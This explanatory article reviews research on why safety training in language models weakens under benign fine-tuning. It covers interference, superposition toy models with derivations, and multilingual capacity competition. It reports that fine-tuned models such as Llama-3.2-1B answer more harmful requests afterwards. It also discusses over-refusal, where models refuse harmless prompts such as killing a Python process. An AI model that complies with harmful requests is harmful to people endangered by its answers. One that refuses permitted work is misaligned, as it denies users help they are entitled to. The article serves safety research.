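# Competition for Model Capacity and the Robustness of Safety Training

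## What capacity, safety training and degradation mean here

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, called its weights. French grammar, long division and refusing to explain how to make a bomb all depend on those weights, so training that improves one behaviour can harm another. Researchers call this harm interference. Developers use safety training to teach a model behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. A common worry is that these behaviours degrade first when the model changes in some other way. One proposed reason is that behaviours compete for the network's limited capacity, and other behaviours displace the safety ones.

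In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta chat model with about a billion weights, on school maths problems. Its accuracy on such problems rose from 9.7% to 35.8%, but the share of 1,840 harmful requests that it answered harmfully also rose, from 9.4% to 11.2%, or about 34 more requests. Training on yes/no reading questions instead raised that share to 17.1%. Nothing in either dataset encouraged harm.

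The effect varies widely. Under the same maths training, the harmful share for another model, Qwen-3-4B, fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after training on the same maths set. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the procedure shift the safety scores. They suspect that most well-meaning developers do not know they are deploying a less safe model.

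### How a model is made, and remade

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the network and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next token better. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text to train Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Another 100 billion tokens strengthen maths, code and question answering, and 50 or 100 billion more teach the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant.

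Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. The developer first trains the model on example requests with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Olmo 3 then goes through preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

Safety training usually happens during these later steps. About 5% of the prompts in the instruction data for Olmo 3 Instruct concern safety (110,295 of 2,152,112), as does about 10% of the preference data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's post-training, including safety training, at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pre-training total.

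Safety data can make up an even smaller share of training. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pre-trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, with roughly 80 million tokens on safety in its supervised fine-tuning data. That is 0.14% of the fine-tuning tokens, or one safety token for every 100,000 tokens of pre-training. Counting tokens exaggerates the gap somewhat because maths and agent examples are longer. Safety makes up about 0.9% of the fine-tuning examples. Later reinforcement learning on the same model also rewards safe behaviour.

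Training often continues after release. For example, a company might train a released model on its own customer-service chats. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) call this pattern "release-and-finetune" in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*. When the new data contain nothing harmful, the training is benign fine-tuning, as in the maths case above.

Most of the experiments on small budgets use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning may change all d × k entries. LoRA leaves W₀ fixed and learns an addition to it,

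W = W₀ + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so at the outset the model behaves exactly as before. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, full fine-tuning has about 151 million numbers to adjust. LoRA with r = 4 has 98,304. Across the whole of GPT-3, the trainable numbers can come to as little as 0.01% of the weights.

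LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged, but that alone does not protect safety. The model's output depends on the sum W₀ + BA, so a small BA can cancel a refusal that W₀ would produce by itself. Subtracting BA restores the original model. Saying that fine-tuning "erases" safety therefore describes the model's current behaviour, and the old behaviour may be recoverable.

### Capacity, and what takes it up

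Capacity here means how much a network of fixed size can represent or compute. It can be measured in dimensions, parameters (another word for weights) or bits. A.X K2, for example, has 7,168 dimensions, because its layers pass along 7,168 numbers for each token. It has 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion act on any one token. SK Telecom released the weights at 8 bits each and also tested a 4-bit version, which halved the memory for weights and kept 99.0% of the accuracy without changing the number of dimensions or parameters. A claim that a model has "run out of capacity" is therefore unclear without a stated measure. The number of dimensions also doesn't cap the number of features (properties of the input) a layer can represent, because networks can store features along overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

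A behaviour is a regular way of responding to some class of inputs. Safety behaviours include refusing to help with a burglary and avoiding biased answers. A capability is an ability not aimed at safety, such as solving equations or writing code. This distinction is based on purpose, and safety behaviours and capabilities are not necessarily separate in the model's weights. For example, refusing the right requests requires understanding them quite well.

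### Keeping score

Researchers usually measure lost safety by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. Despite the word "attack", these requests include ones asked plainly, with no attempt to trick the model.

Some researchers measure compliance by checking whether the model refused, others by checking whether its answer was harmful, and the two methods can give different results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs* used one automatic judge for compliance and another, Meta's Llama Guard 3, for harm. Compliance rates were generally higher than harm rates because some answers engaged with a harmful request safely. For the smallest Llama model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) labels refusal and harm separately for this reason. *Narration-of-Thought*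 (2026) had a similar problem in its experiments, where some models steered users towards support services and the classifier counted this as compliance.

Broken output can also distort the measured harm rate. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-3-4B's recorded harm rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained this way answered safety questions with single letters, many of which Llama Guard judged unsafe. Much of the increase is therefore probably an artefact, and the 17.1% for the Llama model after yes/no training may be partly one too. The maths result is a smaller but more reliable example, though the choice of test matters there too. After training on the same maths problems, the larger Llama-3.1-8B was safer than before on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

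A model that refused everything would have a perfect ASR and no use. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest, a common test, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 that are really unsafe. A newer set, in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), makes some of its unsafe prompts by removing or changing whatever made a safe prompt safe. The score itself is a simple average,

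over-refusal rate = harmless prompts refused ÷ harmless prompts asked,

although someone must again decide what a refusal is. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each answer with a list of standard refusals and counts a close match, whatever comes afterwards. That rule catches stock phrases well, and could miss a refusal in unusual words.

Capability scores also depend on answer format, although they look more reliable because a program extracts each final answer and checks it against the correct one. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B got 19.3% on science questions that mostly had four options, where guessing would give about 25%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that differences in answer format may hide what a model knows. Fine-tuning can therefore raise or lower a score partly by changing how well the model follows the expected format.

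### What "first" could mean

The claim that safety degrades first has at least three readings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

It may mean that safety falls *earlier*, with refusals starting to fail before capabilities do during a single run of further training. Only repeated measurement can show this. In the fine-tuning runs of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, safety generally worsened during the first two passes through the data and then improved, so a single test at the end would have missed most of the change.

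Degradation may mean that safety falls *further* than a comparable capability under the same change. Whether it does depends on what counts as comparable. A ten-point rise in attack success rate (ASR) and a ten-point drop in maths accuracy are not equal amounts of damage, because the tests have different floors, ceilings and difficulty. A fair comparison for refusal would be a skill that the model learned at about the same stage and from about as much data, rather than arithmetic, which it has practised since pre-training.

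Or it may mean that safety falls *while general quality scores hold*. This reading matters most in practice, since a developer who checks only the usual benchmarks will miss the decline. It is also the easiest to satisfy, because a general score averages many abilities and can stay steady even when safety is just one of several things that got worse.

Olmo 3 Instruct 7B shows how these readings can differ. Between preference training and the final model, its safety score fell from 89.9 to 87.6 while its score on a maths benchmark rose from 79.6 to 87.3. That fits the last reading, but its score on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20.7 to 14.1 over the same step, so safety did not fall the most.

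### Three possible causes

If safety falls when a model learns a new task, one possible cause is a **shortage of capacity**, meaning that no setting of the weights at that model size gives both full safety and full performance on the new task. Better training could then shift the shortfall between safety and the new task but could not remove it.

**Overwriting** can happen even when a network has plenty of spare capacity. Some setting of the weights may well support both maths and refusal, but fine-tuning on maths alone rewards only maths. If the maths update changes weights that refusal depends on, nothing in the training acts to preserve refusal. A large loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting.

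The remaining possible explanation is **weak installation**. Safety may break down easily because the model learned it late, from little data or in a narrow form. There is some reason to suspect narrowness. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that, in a sample from a widely used safety dataset, most of the examples containing a refusal give the refusal first and then a reason. A model could learn the opening phrase without learning much about harm. Not every developer trains this way. SK Telecom's filters, for example, favour a useful, safe answer over a blanket refusal where such an answer is possible.

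Each of these causes should make degradation depend differently on model size, the order of training, and replay, which means mixing examples of the old behaviour into the new training.

| Cause | Larger model | Order of training | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of capacity | Loss shrinks as room grows | Matters less; training on everything together still leaves something short | Saves safety at the new task's expense |
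| Overwriting | Loss can persist despite spare room | Matters greatly; what came earlier is at risk, and training together avoids the loss | A little can work at small cost to the new task |
| Weak installation | Size alone does not cure it | Earlier, longer or broader safety training holds better | Helps, but well-installed safety needs less of it |

The predictions are tendencies, and the causes can combine. A nearly full network may have fewer ways to absorb an update without harming existing behaviour, which makes overwriting worse. Once overwriting begins, the most weakly installed behaviours may degrade first. Neither shortage nor overwriting alone explains why *safety* should degrade first, because both threaten any behaviour outside the new training data. Each explanation needs a further reason why refusal would degrade more than, say, spelling.

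Existing experiments show how hard the causes of degradation are to separate. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested replay in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* by adding safety examples to the 20,000 general instructions used to fine-tune a Llama 2 model. Without safety examples, the model's answers to harmful requests averaged 2.37 on a harm scale from 0 to 4. Adding 150 random safety examples lowered the average to 1.48, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 0.57, though too many made the model reject harmless requests. Such a small addition could help whether fine-tuning had overwritten the safety training or the safety training had been weakly installed in the first place.

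*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.7-billion-parameter models that received safety material from the start of pre-training, from 20% of the way through, from 60%, or not at all. After fine-tuning on maths, the models that began at 20% were the safest under ordinary text generation. Since all the models were the same size, this supports a role for installation. Models that started earlier also received more safety material, which makes the comparison less clear, but the models that received the most were not the safest.

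Model size isn't a clean measure of capacity either. Zhao and colleagues trained models of 334 million to 7 billion parameters on a mixture of biased, unbiased and unrelated examples, then on safe ones. The smallest model forgot all three kinds at similar rates, while larger models forgot the biased examples faster than the other two kinds. They suggest that a small model, with less capacity, may override old knowledge more randomly. That is a reasonable guess, but the largest model came from a different family than the rest, so size wasn't the only difference between the models.

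A more telling experiment would train some models on safety and the new task together, and train others of the same size on the same data in sequence, safety first and then the new task. If the joint models manage both and the sequential ones lose safety, the models were large enough and the training order caused the loss. If the joint models also fall short but larger ones trained the same way do not, limited capacity is the more likely cause. The experiment could also train in a harmless habit, such as ending each answer with a fixed phrase, using as many examples as refusal and at the same stage. If the habit fades as fast as refusal does, the fragility probably comes from how the model learned both.

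## How a network stores more features than it has dimensions

A shortage of capacity can weaken safety behaviours only if features compete for that capacity. Nobody can yet list all the features of a large language model, so researchers study this competition in networks small enough to inspect completely. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues built the small network that most later work starts from.

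### The toy model

The network receives a list of d feature values, f = (f₁, …, f_d). A value is zero when its feature is absent and positive when it is present. One feature might stand for "this text is in French" and another for "this text mentions a poison". The network must squeeze the list through a layer with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than d, and then reconstruct it. The layer holds

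h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where w_i, a column of the weight matrix W, is the direction that stands for feature i. To read the features back, the network compares h with each of the same directions, adds a bias b (one adjustable constant per feature) and applies a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone:

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared errors (f_i − f̂_i)², each multiplied by an importance I_i. The importance stands for how much a feature would help a real network's predictions.

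Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of this research, split such a readout into signal and cross-talk. If every direction has length 1, the readout for feature i, before the bias and the ReLU, is

w_i·h = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) f_j.

The term f_i is the signal. The sum is cross-talk, which leaks in from every other feature that is present and whose direction overlaps with w_i. Perpendicular directions have no overlap and cause no cross-talk, but m dimensions have room for only m perpendicular directions. Any further feature forces some overlap, and the total has a lower limit:

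Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)² ≥ d(d − m)/m.

The proof uses a table of all the overlaps w_i·w_j, with d rows and d columns. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of the table add up to d. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of their squares is therefore at least d²/m, which it reaches when m eigenvalues are all d/m. That sum equals the sum of all the squared entries, so subtracting d for the diagonal shows that the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least d(d − m)/m.

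For five features in two dimensions, the limit is 7.5, which is a lot of overlap for 20 ordered pairs. The limit is much less restrictive in a wide layer. A layer with 7,168 dimensions, the width of SK Telecom's A.X K2, could hold ten times that many directions with a typical overlap of only about 0.011.

The error that overlap causes depends on the readout as well as the geometry described by the bound. Without the ReLU, the toy network never gains by storing more than m features, but the ReLU can make overlap harmless. For example, three directions in a plane can be 120 degrees apart, so that each pair overlaps by −1/2. If only one feature is present, with value 1, the readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. If all three features are present equally, the directions cancel and h is zero, so no readout can distinguish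 this input from an empty one.

Superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

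### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case by hand. Suppose the layer has one dimension, and the French feature and the poison feature are each 0 or 1. Each is present with probability p, independently of the other.

The network could use the whole dimension for French and always predict that poison is absent. It then makes a squared error of 1 whenever poison is present, so the average squared error is p.

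Alternatively, the network could point the two features in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only French is present, h is 1, and if only poison is present, h is −1. Both readouts are right in either case. If both features are present, they cancel and both readouts are 0, which makes two errors. This happens with probability p², so the average error is 2p².

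Sharing gives a lower loss than dropping a feature whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, dropping the poison feature gives a loss of 0.01, fifty times the 0.0002 from sharing. Shi and colleagues point out that guessing a dropped feature's average would be better than guessing zero. That lowers the loss from dropping to p(1 − p) and moves the break-even point to one third, but it makes little difference for rare features.

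Safety features may be rarer than other features and may also differ from them in importance, which the equal case doesn't cover. The following extension is an original calculation, not a published result. Let French be present with probability p₁ and poison with probability p₂. Each mistake about French adds 1 to the loss, and each mistake about poison adds I.

- Dropping poison costs I·p₂.
- Sharing costs p₁·p₂·(1 + I), because both readouts fail when both features are present.

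Sharing is worse than dropping poison only if p₁p₂(1 + I) is greater than I·p₂. The factor p₂ cancels, which leaves

I < p₁/(1 − p₁).

If French appears in 10% of texts, the network should drop the poison feature only if a mistake about poison matters less than one ninth as much as a mistake about French. This threshold is the same whether poison comes up in one text in a hundred or one in a million, because a rarer feature brings less benefit but also collides with French proportionally less often.

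The network could also drop French and give poison the whole dimension, which gives a loss of p₁. This is better than sharing when I exceeds (1 − p₂)/p₂. If French appears in 10% of texts and poison in 0.1%, the best solution is to drop poison when I is below 0.11, give it the whole dimension when I is above 999, and let the two share otherwise.

A feature's rarity matters more once a layer is crowded. Elhage and colleagues stored five equally important features in two dimensions, each present 5% of the time, and the best arrangement was a pentagon. When they made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement left it out and placed the other four in two opposite pairs. This is likely because neighbouring corners of a pentagon overlap positively, by about 0.31, so the ReLU alone does not remove the interference between them. The other features therefore disturb the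 rare feature's readout even when the rare feature is absent. As the feature becomes rarer, this error stays the same while the benefit of storing the feature shrinks.

### Which features get room

To describe how features divide up a layer, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, defined the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (w_i·w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²,

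where the sum includes j = i. Roughly, C_i is the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. It is 1 if w_i is perpendicular to every other direction, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair and 2/5 for each corner of a pentagon. A feature with no direction has C_i = 0. The capacities in a layer add up to at most m, so once the layer is full, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose it.

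Training lowers the loss most when capacity goes to the features where it helps most. At the best allocation, a small increase in capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if, even at C_i = 1, a further increase would reduce the loss by more than this shared amount, and it gets no capacity if even the first increase would reduce the loss by less.

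Scherlis and colleagues worked out the cut-offs for a small network that computes a weighted sum of squared features. Let v_i be the weight of feature i, which serves as its importance, and let λ be a number that rises as dimensions become scarcer. The feature gets its own dimension if v_i > λ, and the network drops it if

v_i < 2λ/(k − 1).

A feature whose importance falls between these values shares dimensions with other features. Here k is the kurtosis of the features, which is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large, and is 3 for a normal distribution. If k is 3 or less, the middle range disappears and every feature is either fully stored or dropped. For features that are present 5% of the time, with values spread evenly around zero, k is 36. A feature then needs only about 6% of the importance required for a full dimension to get part of one. The model holds each feature's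 overall variance fixed, so rarer features are also stronger when they appear. The result may therefore overstate how easily rare features in real data get stored.

A network can drop a feature that is as common and as important as the ones it keeps. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with 10,000 features, all equally frequent and equally important, with about 50 present in each input. In narrow layers, one group of features had directions of normal length, and the directions of the rest had shrunk almost to zero. These layers still stored more features than they had dimensions. Wider layers kept more features until, at a critical width, they kept all of them.

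The critical width grows roughly as E·log(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number present at once. For 10,000 features with 50 present, this is about 265, times a constant the formula doesn't specify. Doubling the number of features present at once therefore raises the required width much more than doubling the total. The formula comes from comparing the error caused by dropping a feature, which doesn't depend on the width, with the error from the cross-talk the feature adds if kept, which falls as the layer widens.

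When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the network was more likely to keep the frequent ones, and it needed a wider layer to store every feature. Because all the features were equally important, the experiment can't show whether greater importance would keep a rare feature from being lost.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler, linear network that learns many tasks at once. A layer with N dimensions keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a feature's task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to the loss on that task. This suggests that a network can keep a rare feature if it matters enough to its task. The linear network has no ReLU, so its features can't share a dimension as the French and poison features do, and any feature below the cut-off is lost entirely.

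### Storing features and computing with them

C_i measures one kind of capacity, and other measures can give very different results for the same layer. The table lists five counts from the survey by Shi and colleagues for a layer with m dimensions.

| What "capacity" counts | How it depends on the width m |
|---|---|
| Directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another | Can grow exponentially with m |
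| Features that one fixed linear readout can recover, with k present at once | Needs m to grow roughly as k² |
| Features that a search for the sparsest explanation can recover, with k present at once | Needs m to grow roughly as k, times a logarithm |
| States the layer can distinguish if each number has 8 bits | 8m bits |
| Chosen pairwise combinations that a shallow network can compute | At most about m²/log m |

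A layer may have room for a huge number of directions and still be too narrow for a simple readout to recover many features that are present at the same time. Whether a layer is full therefore depends on the readout as well as the width.

The bottom row concerns computing, which needs more room than storing. A layer only has to keep a feature's value recoverable to store it, but computing a new feature, such as "the text asks for instructions AND mentions a poison", requires weights that combine the right inputs and ignore the wrong ones. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit that quantifies this difference. A layer can store exponentially many sparse yes/no features, but a network of fixed depth that must be able to compute any chosen list of pairwise combinations can handle only about m²/log m of them. This is because longer lists take more bits to specify, and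 an m × m weight matrix has only m² entries, each with limited precision. The limit applies to a network that could be set to compute any such list, and a single fixed computation may need much less room.

Refusal depends largely on computing with features. A model has to distinguish a request for instructions from a history question about the same poison and answer the two differently. If capacity does run short for refusal, the model may have too few weights to combine features even though it still has ample room to store them.

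Shi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained 50 neurons to compute a simple function of each of 100 features. With the usual squared error, the network computed the function for only half of the features. When they penalized large errors more heavily, by raising errors to higher powers, the errors spread almost evenly over all 100. The network was the same size in both cases, so whether a feature is kept depends on the training objective as well as the network's size.

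The number of neurons and the number of weights are different resources. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained a network with eight hidden neurons to check whether an input satisfied any of eight conditions, each of which required four particular inputs to be on. They then split each neuron in two and divided its incoming weights between the halves, so the number of non-zero weights stayed the same. Accuracy rose from 78.7% to 99.4% when they kept the inputs of each condition together, and to 88.7% when they split the weights at random. In further runs, such splits raised the total of the C_i values, and accuracy generally improved most in networks with few neurons for the number of conditions. This is good evidence that crowding reduces accuracy in small networks, but Kong and colleagues did not test transformers, the type of network behind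 large language models.

### Evidence from trained networks

In a trained language model, researchers know neither the features nor their directions, so they rely on indirect signs. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models. They ran the same set of about 10 million tokens through two models and paired a neuron from one with a neuron from the other if each was the other's closest match in when and how strongly it activated. They call these matched neurons Rosetta neurons. The language models came from four families and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

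Larger models had more Rosetta neurons, but the number grew only as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At those rates, a model with 50 times as many neurons would have only about 7 to 15 times as many shared ones. Untrained networks showed no such trend.

Dravid and colleagues measured a neuron's selectivity by how strongly its output weights favour a small set of tokens. Rosetta neurons became more selective in larger models, while the average for the remaining neurons stayed near zero. Rosetta neurons in larger models also responded more to specialised material such as code and mathematics. One Rosetta neuron in a model with 6.9 billion parameters distinguished JavaScript from the other code in a mixed collection almost perfectly.

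Dravid and colleagues' explanation is close to the allocation rule of Scherlis and colleagues, in which a network has limited capacity for isolating features in single neurons and uses it for the most important ones, while the many less important features stay mixed. If importance falls off steadily from one feature to the next, the number of isolated features grows more slowly than the network. The observed growth fits this account, but other explanations could fit it too, because Dravid and colleagues did not derive the pattern from how training works. They also measured selectivity through proxies and studied only structure visible in single neurons.

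Huang and colleagues tested the competition more directly by adding new tasks to the pre-training data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. Because the researchers controlled how often each task appeared, this is stronger evidence that low-utility behaviours lose the competition for capacity in real language models, though none of the added tasks was refusal.

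These results do not directly support claims about C_i values inside a chat model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The toy features are mostly independent and each has a single direction, but some real features do not fit that description. Shi and colleagues, for example, cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week around a circle. Random starting weights can also produce neurons that respond to several unrelated things, even in a network with room to spare, so such neurons do not prove that features are crowded. The exact thresholds and shapes are specific to the toy models, but the qualitative pattern probably carries over: features can share space, sharing adds little to the loss when they seldom occur together, and features that do little for the training loss are the most vulnerable to losing capacity.

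### What would make refusal lose out

Suppose that refusal depends on a feature such as "this request would help someone cause harm". Other features could crowd it out only if the network were short of room. Even the small Llama-3.2-1B gave few harmful answers before fine-tuning, so it evidently had room for refusal alongside everything else it had learned, though this doesn't show that it also had room for better maths.

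The harm feature would also have to do little to lower the training loss. It is certainly rare, because little of the training data concerns safety. But rarity may not be enough to displace it, since a rare feature also causes few collisions, as the calculation for French and poison shows. Each occurrence probably matters a good deal during safety training, because it determines whether the whole answer is a refusal or a set of instructions. Recognising harm may also be useful in pre-training, for instance in predicting how a news story about a poisoning continues. If so, refusal can use features that are already unlikely to be displaced.

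In these models, however, a feature's importance is its effect on the training loss, which can differ greatly from how much people care about it. A developer may consider one usable recipe for a nerve agent worse than a million arithmetic errors, but unless the training objective reflects this, the recipe counts as one bad answer among many. Refusal features would be most at risk of losing capacity if developers valued them for the harm they prevent but training rewarded them only for the few examples they improve.

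Another possible route is a collision, in which the harm feature overlaps with features that are often present in the same requests, such as the topic, the language or the format of the answer. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks tend to avoid such overlap by giving perpendicular directions to features that occur together. When there was too little room, some networks merged two such features into one that represented their sum. If dangerous-sounding words and harmful intent nearly always appear together in safety training, a crowded model might keep only the mixture. It would then refuse "How can I kill a Python process?", so crowding could cause over-refusal without weakening the refusal of harmful requests. None of these experiments tests this conjecture.

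In benign fine-tuning, the harm feature never occurs in the new data, so p₂ is zero. Dropping the feature then adds I·p₂ = 0 to the new training loss, and sharing adds p₁·p₂·(1 + I) = 0, so that loss favors neither removing the feature nor keeping it. A new feature that needs the space can take it without raising the loss, but if the network has room to spare, the allocation rule does not predict that refusal will weaken. If refusal weakens anyway, overwriting is the likelier cause.

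## Competition between languages, skills and refusals trained together

Competition for capacity is easiest to measure between languages, because a researcher can add languages to the training data a few at a time, keep the model the same size and check the loss in each language separately. But a new language often leaves the others with less training text as well as less capacity, so it is hard to tell whether a higher loss comes from competition or from having less data, and the same problem arises with refusal.

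### The curse of multilinguality

When a model trains on several languages at once, text in one can improve performance in another, because languages share words, scripts and subject matter. Researchers call this transfer. In negative interference, training on one language instead worsens performance in another. In 2020, Alexis Conneau and colleagues introduced the term "curse of multilinguality" for the effect of training on more and more languages. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) describes how adding languages to a model of fixed size helps at first, especially for languages with little text, but eventually worsens performance.

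*On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov, 2020) compared models trained on one of six languages with models of the same design trained on that language plus English. After both were fine-tuned on tasks in that language, the bilingual models were worse on average at finding names in text (84.7 against 86.9 out of 100), labelling parts of speech (88.4 against 91.4) and answering questions (58.6 against 62.0).

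Earlier studies had mostly reported such losses for languages with plenty of text. Here Telugu had the largest drop in name-finding, from 82.1 to 76.2, despite having only 300,000 sentences. Swahili, with 200,000, gained a point, apparently because the Swahili-only model overfitted its small dataset. To check this, Wang and colleagues cut the French data to 100,000 sentences. The bilingual model then scored 83.2, compared with 81.7 for the French-only model. With all the French data, the bilingual model had scored 86.5 and the French-only model 88.0. A second language can therefore improve results when the first is short of text, although it can lower them otherwise.

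All the models trained for the same number of steps, so a bilingual model trained on each language for fewer steps, which could explain part of the drop. But when Wang and colleagues gave each language its own feed-forward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately), the average name-finding score rose to 86.5 with no extra steps. Sharing weights probably caused much of the harm, though the separate layers also made the model larger.

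The most detailed measurements come from Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, who ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Some of their models trained on a single language and others on evenly mixed text in up to 50. They fitted the loss in any one language with the formula

L = L_∞ + A·K^0.11/N^α + B·K^(−0.04)/D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens in the language being tested. L_∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The term with N is the error due to limited model size, and the term with D is the error due to limited data.

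The exponent 0.11 measures competition. Going from one language to 50 multiplies the size error by 50^0.11, or about 1.54. The exponent −0.04 measures transfer, and the same increase in languages shrinks the data error by about 14%, provided each language keeps all its own text.

According to Longpre and colleagues, the way to cover four times as many languages with the least compute, without making any of them worse, is to use 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then has 32% less text than before, and transfer between languages makes up the difference. A model with 1.4 billion parameters could therefore handle 40 languages as well as one with 1 billion handles ten, so the competition between languages is real but fairly mild.

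The harm also depends on which languages share the model. In two-language experiments, pairs with the same script interfered less than pairs with different scripts. Interference between badly matched pairs was lower in larger models, as one would expect if a shortage of parameters caused it.

### Missing data or competition?

Developers often have a fixed training budget, so each added language leaves less text for the others. The formula from Longpre and colleagues can be used to estimate how much of the harm comes from this loss of text and how much from competition for capacity. The estimate here is an original calculation from their published numbers, which imply that α is about 0.45 and β about 0.15. If the number of languages quadruples while the model size and the total text stay the same, the size error and the data error each grow by about 16%. When developers divide the computing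 budget optimally between model size and data, the data error is about three times the size error, so missing data would cause roughly three quarters of the harm and competition the rest. A model trained for much longer would have a smaller data error, so competition would account for a larger share.

Foroutan and colleagues separated the two causes using models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They first kept the total at 100 billion tokens and raised the share of English. Loss in the other 29 languages stayed fairly stable until English made up about 40% of the text, then rose. They then kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, up to 60% of the mixture. The other languages were largely unaffected, so the harm in the first runs came mostly from having less text in those languages.

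They also raised the number of languages from 25 to 400 in the larger model, with English fixed at 40 billion tokens. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 at both ends of the range. When they boosted the rarer languages, it rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. The first result is a weak test of competition, because the added languages were the least common ones and took up little of the training. Longpre and colleagues ran a much harsher test by giving every language an equal share. This difference probably explains most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies.

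When languages were introduced in stages, loss in the earlier languages rose each time new ones were added and then recovered. The non-English languages ended up at about the same loss whatever the order. Foroutan and colleagues take this as a sign that interference comes from fixed capacity. But every run ended with a long period of training on all the languages together, so the losses would also converge if there were little interference.

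*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (Rahbar, 2026) found a much larger effect in a much smaller model, which had 1.49 million parameters. The model was trained to turn informal spellings into standard ones, such as "tmrw" into "tomorrow". Its score was the share of possible corrections it achieved, minus any damage to words that were already right. Averaged over ten languages, the score was 0.312 when the model was trained on each language alone, 0.316 when one other language was added and 0.191 when eleven were added. The score for English fell from 0.384 alone to 0.088 with all the others.

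Rahbar then capped the total amount of text, and the fall from the peak grew from 40% to 52%. Rahbar concludes that data volume does not explain the decline. The uncapped runs are better evidence for this, because each language kept all its examples, while the cap removed some. But even in the uncapped runs, part of the decline could come from too few passes through the data. Training stopped after at most 8,000 steps of 256 words each, which allows about 58 passes through the English data alone but only about seven through all twelve datasets combined. Rahbar acknowledges that the design cannot separate this effect from crowding. Testing a larger model with the same number of passes would help to settle this.

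The results were different for Spanish and Italian. The model damaged more words than it repaired in both languages, but it did less damage when trained with other languages than when trained alone. These datasets had the fewest examples of words that needed changing, about 550 and 920, so the shortage of data seems to have mattered more than any competition between languages.

### Why so few dimensions could be enough

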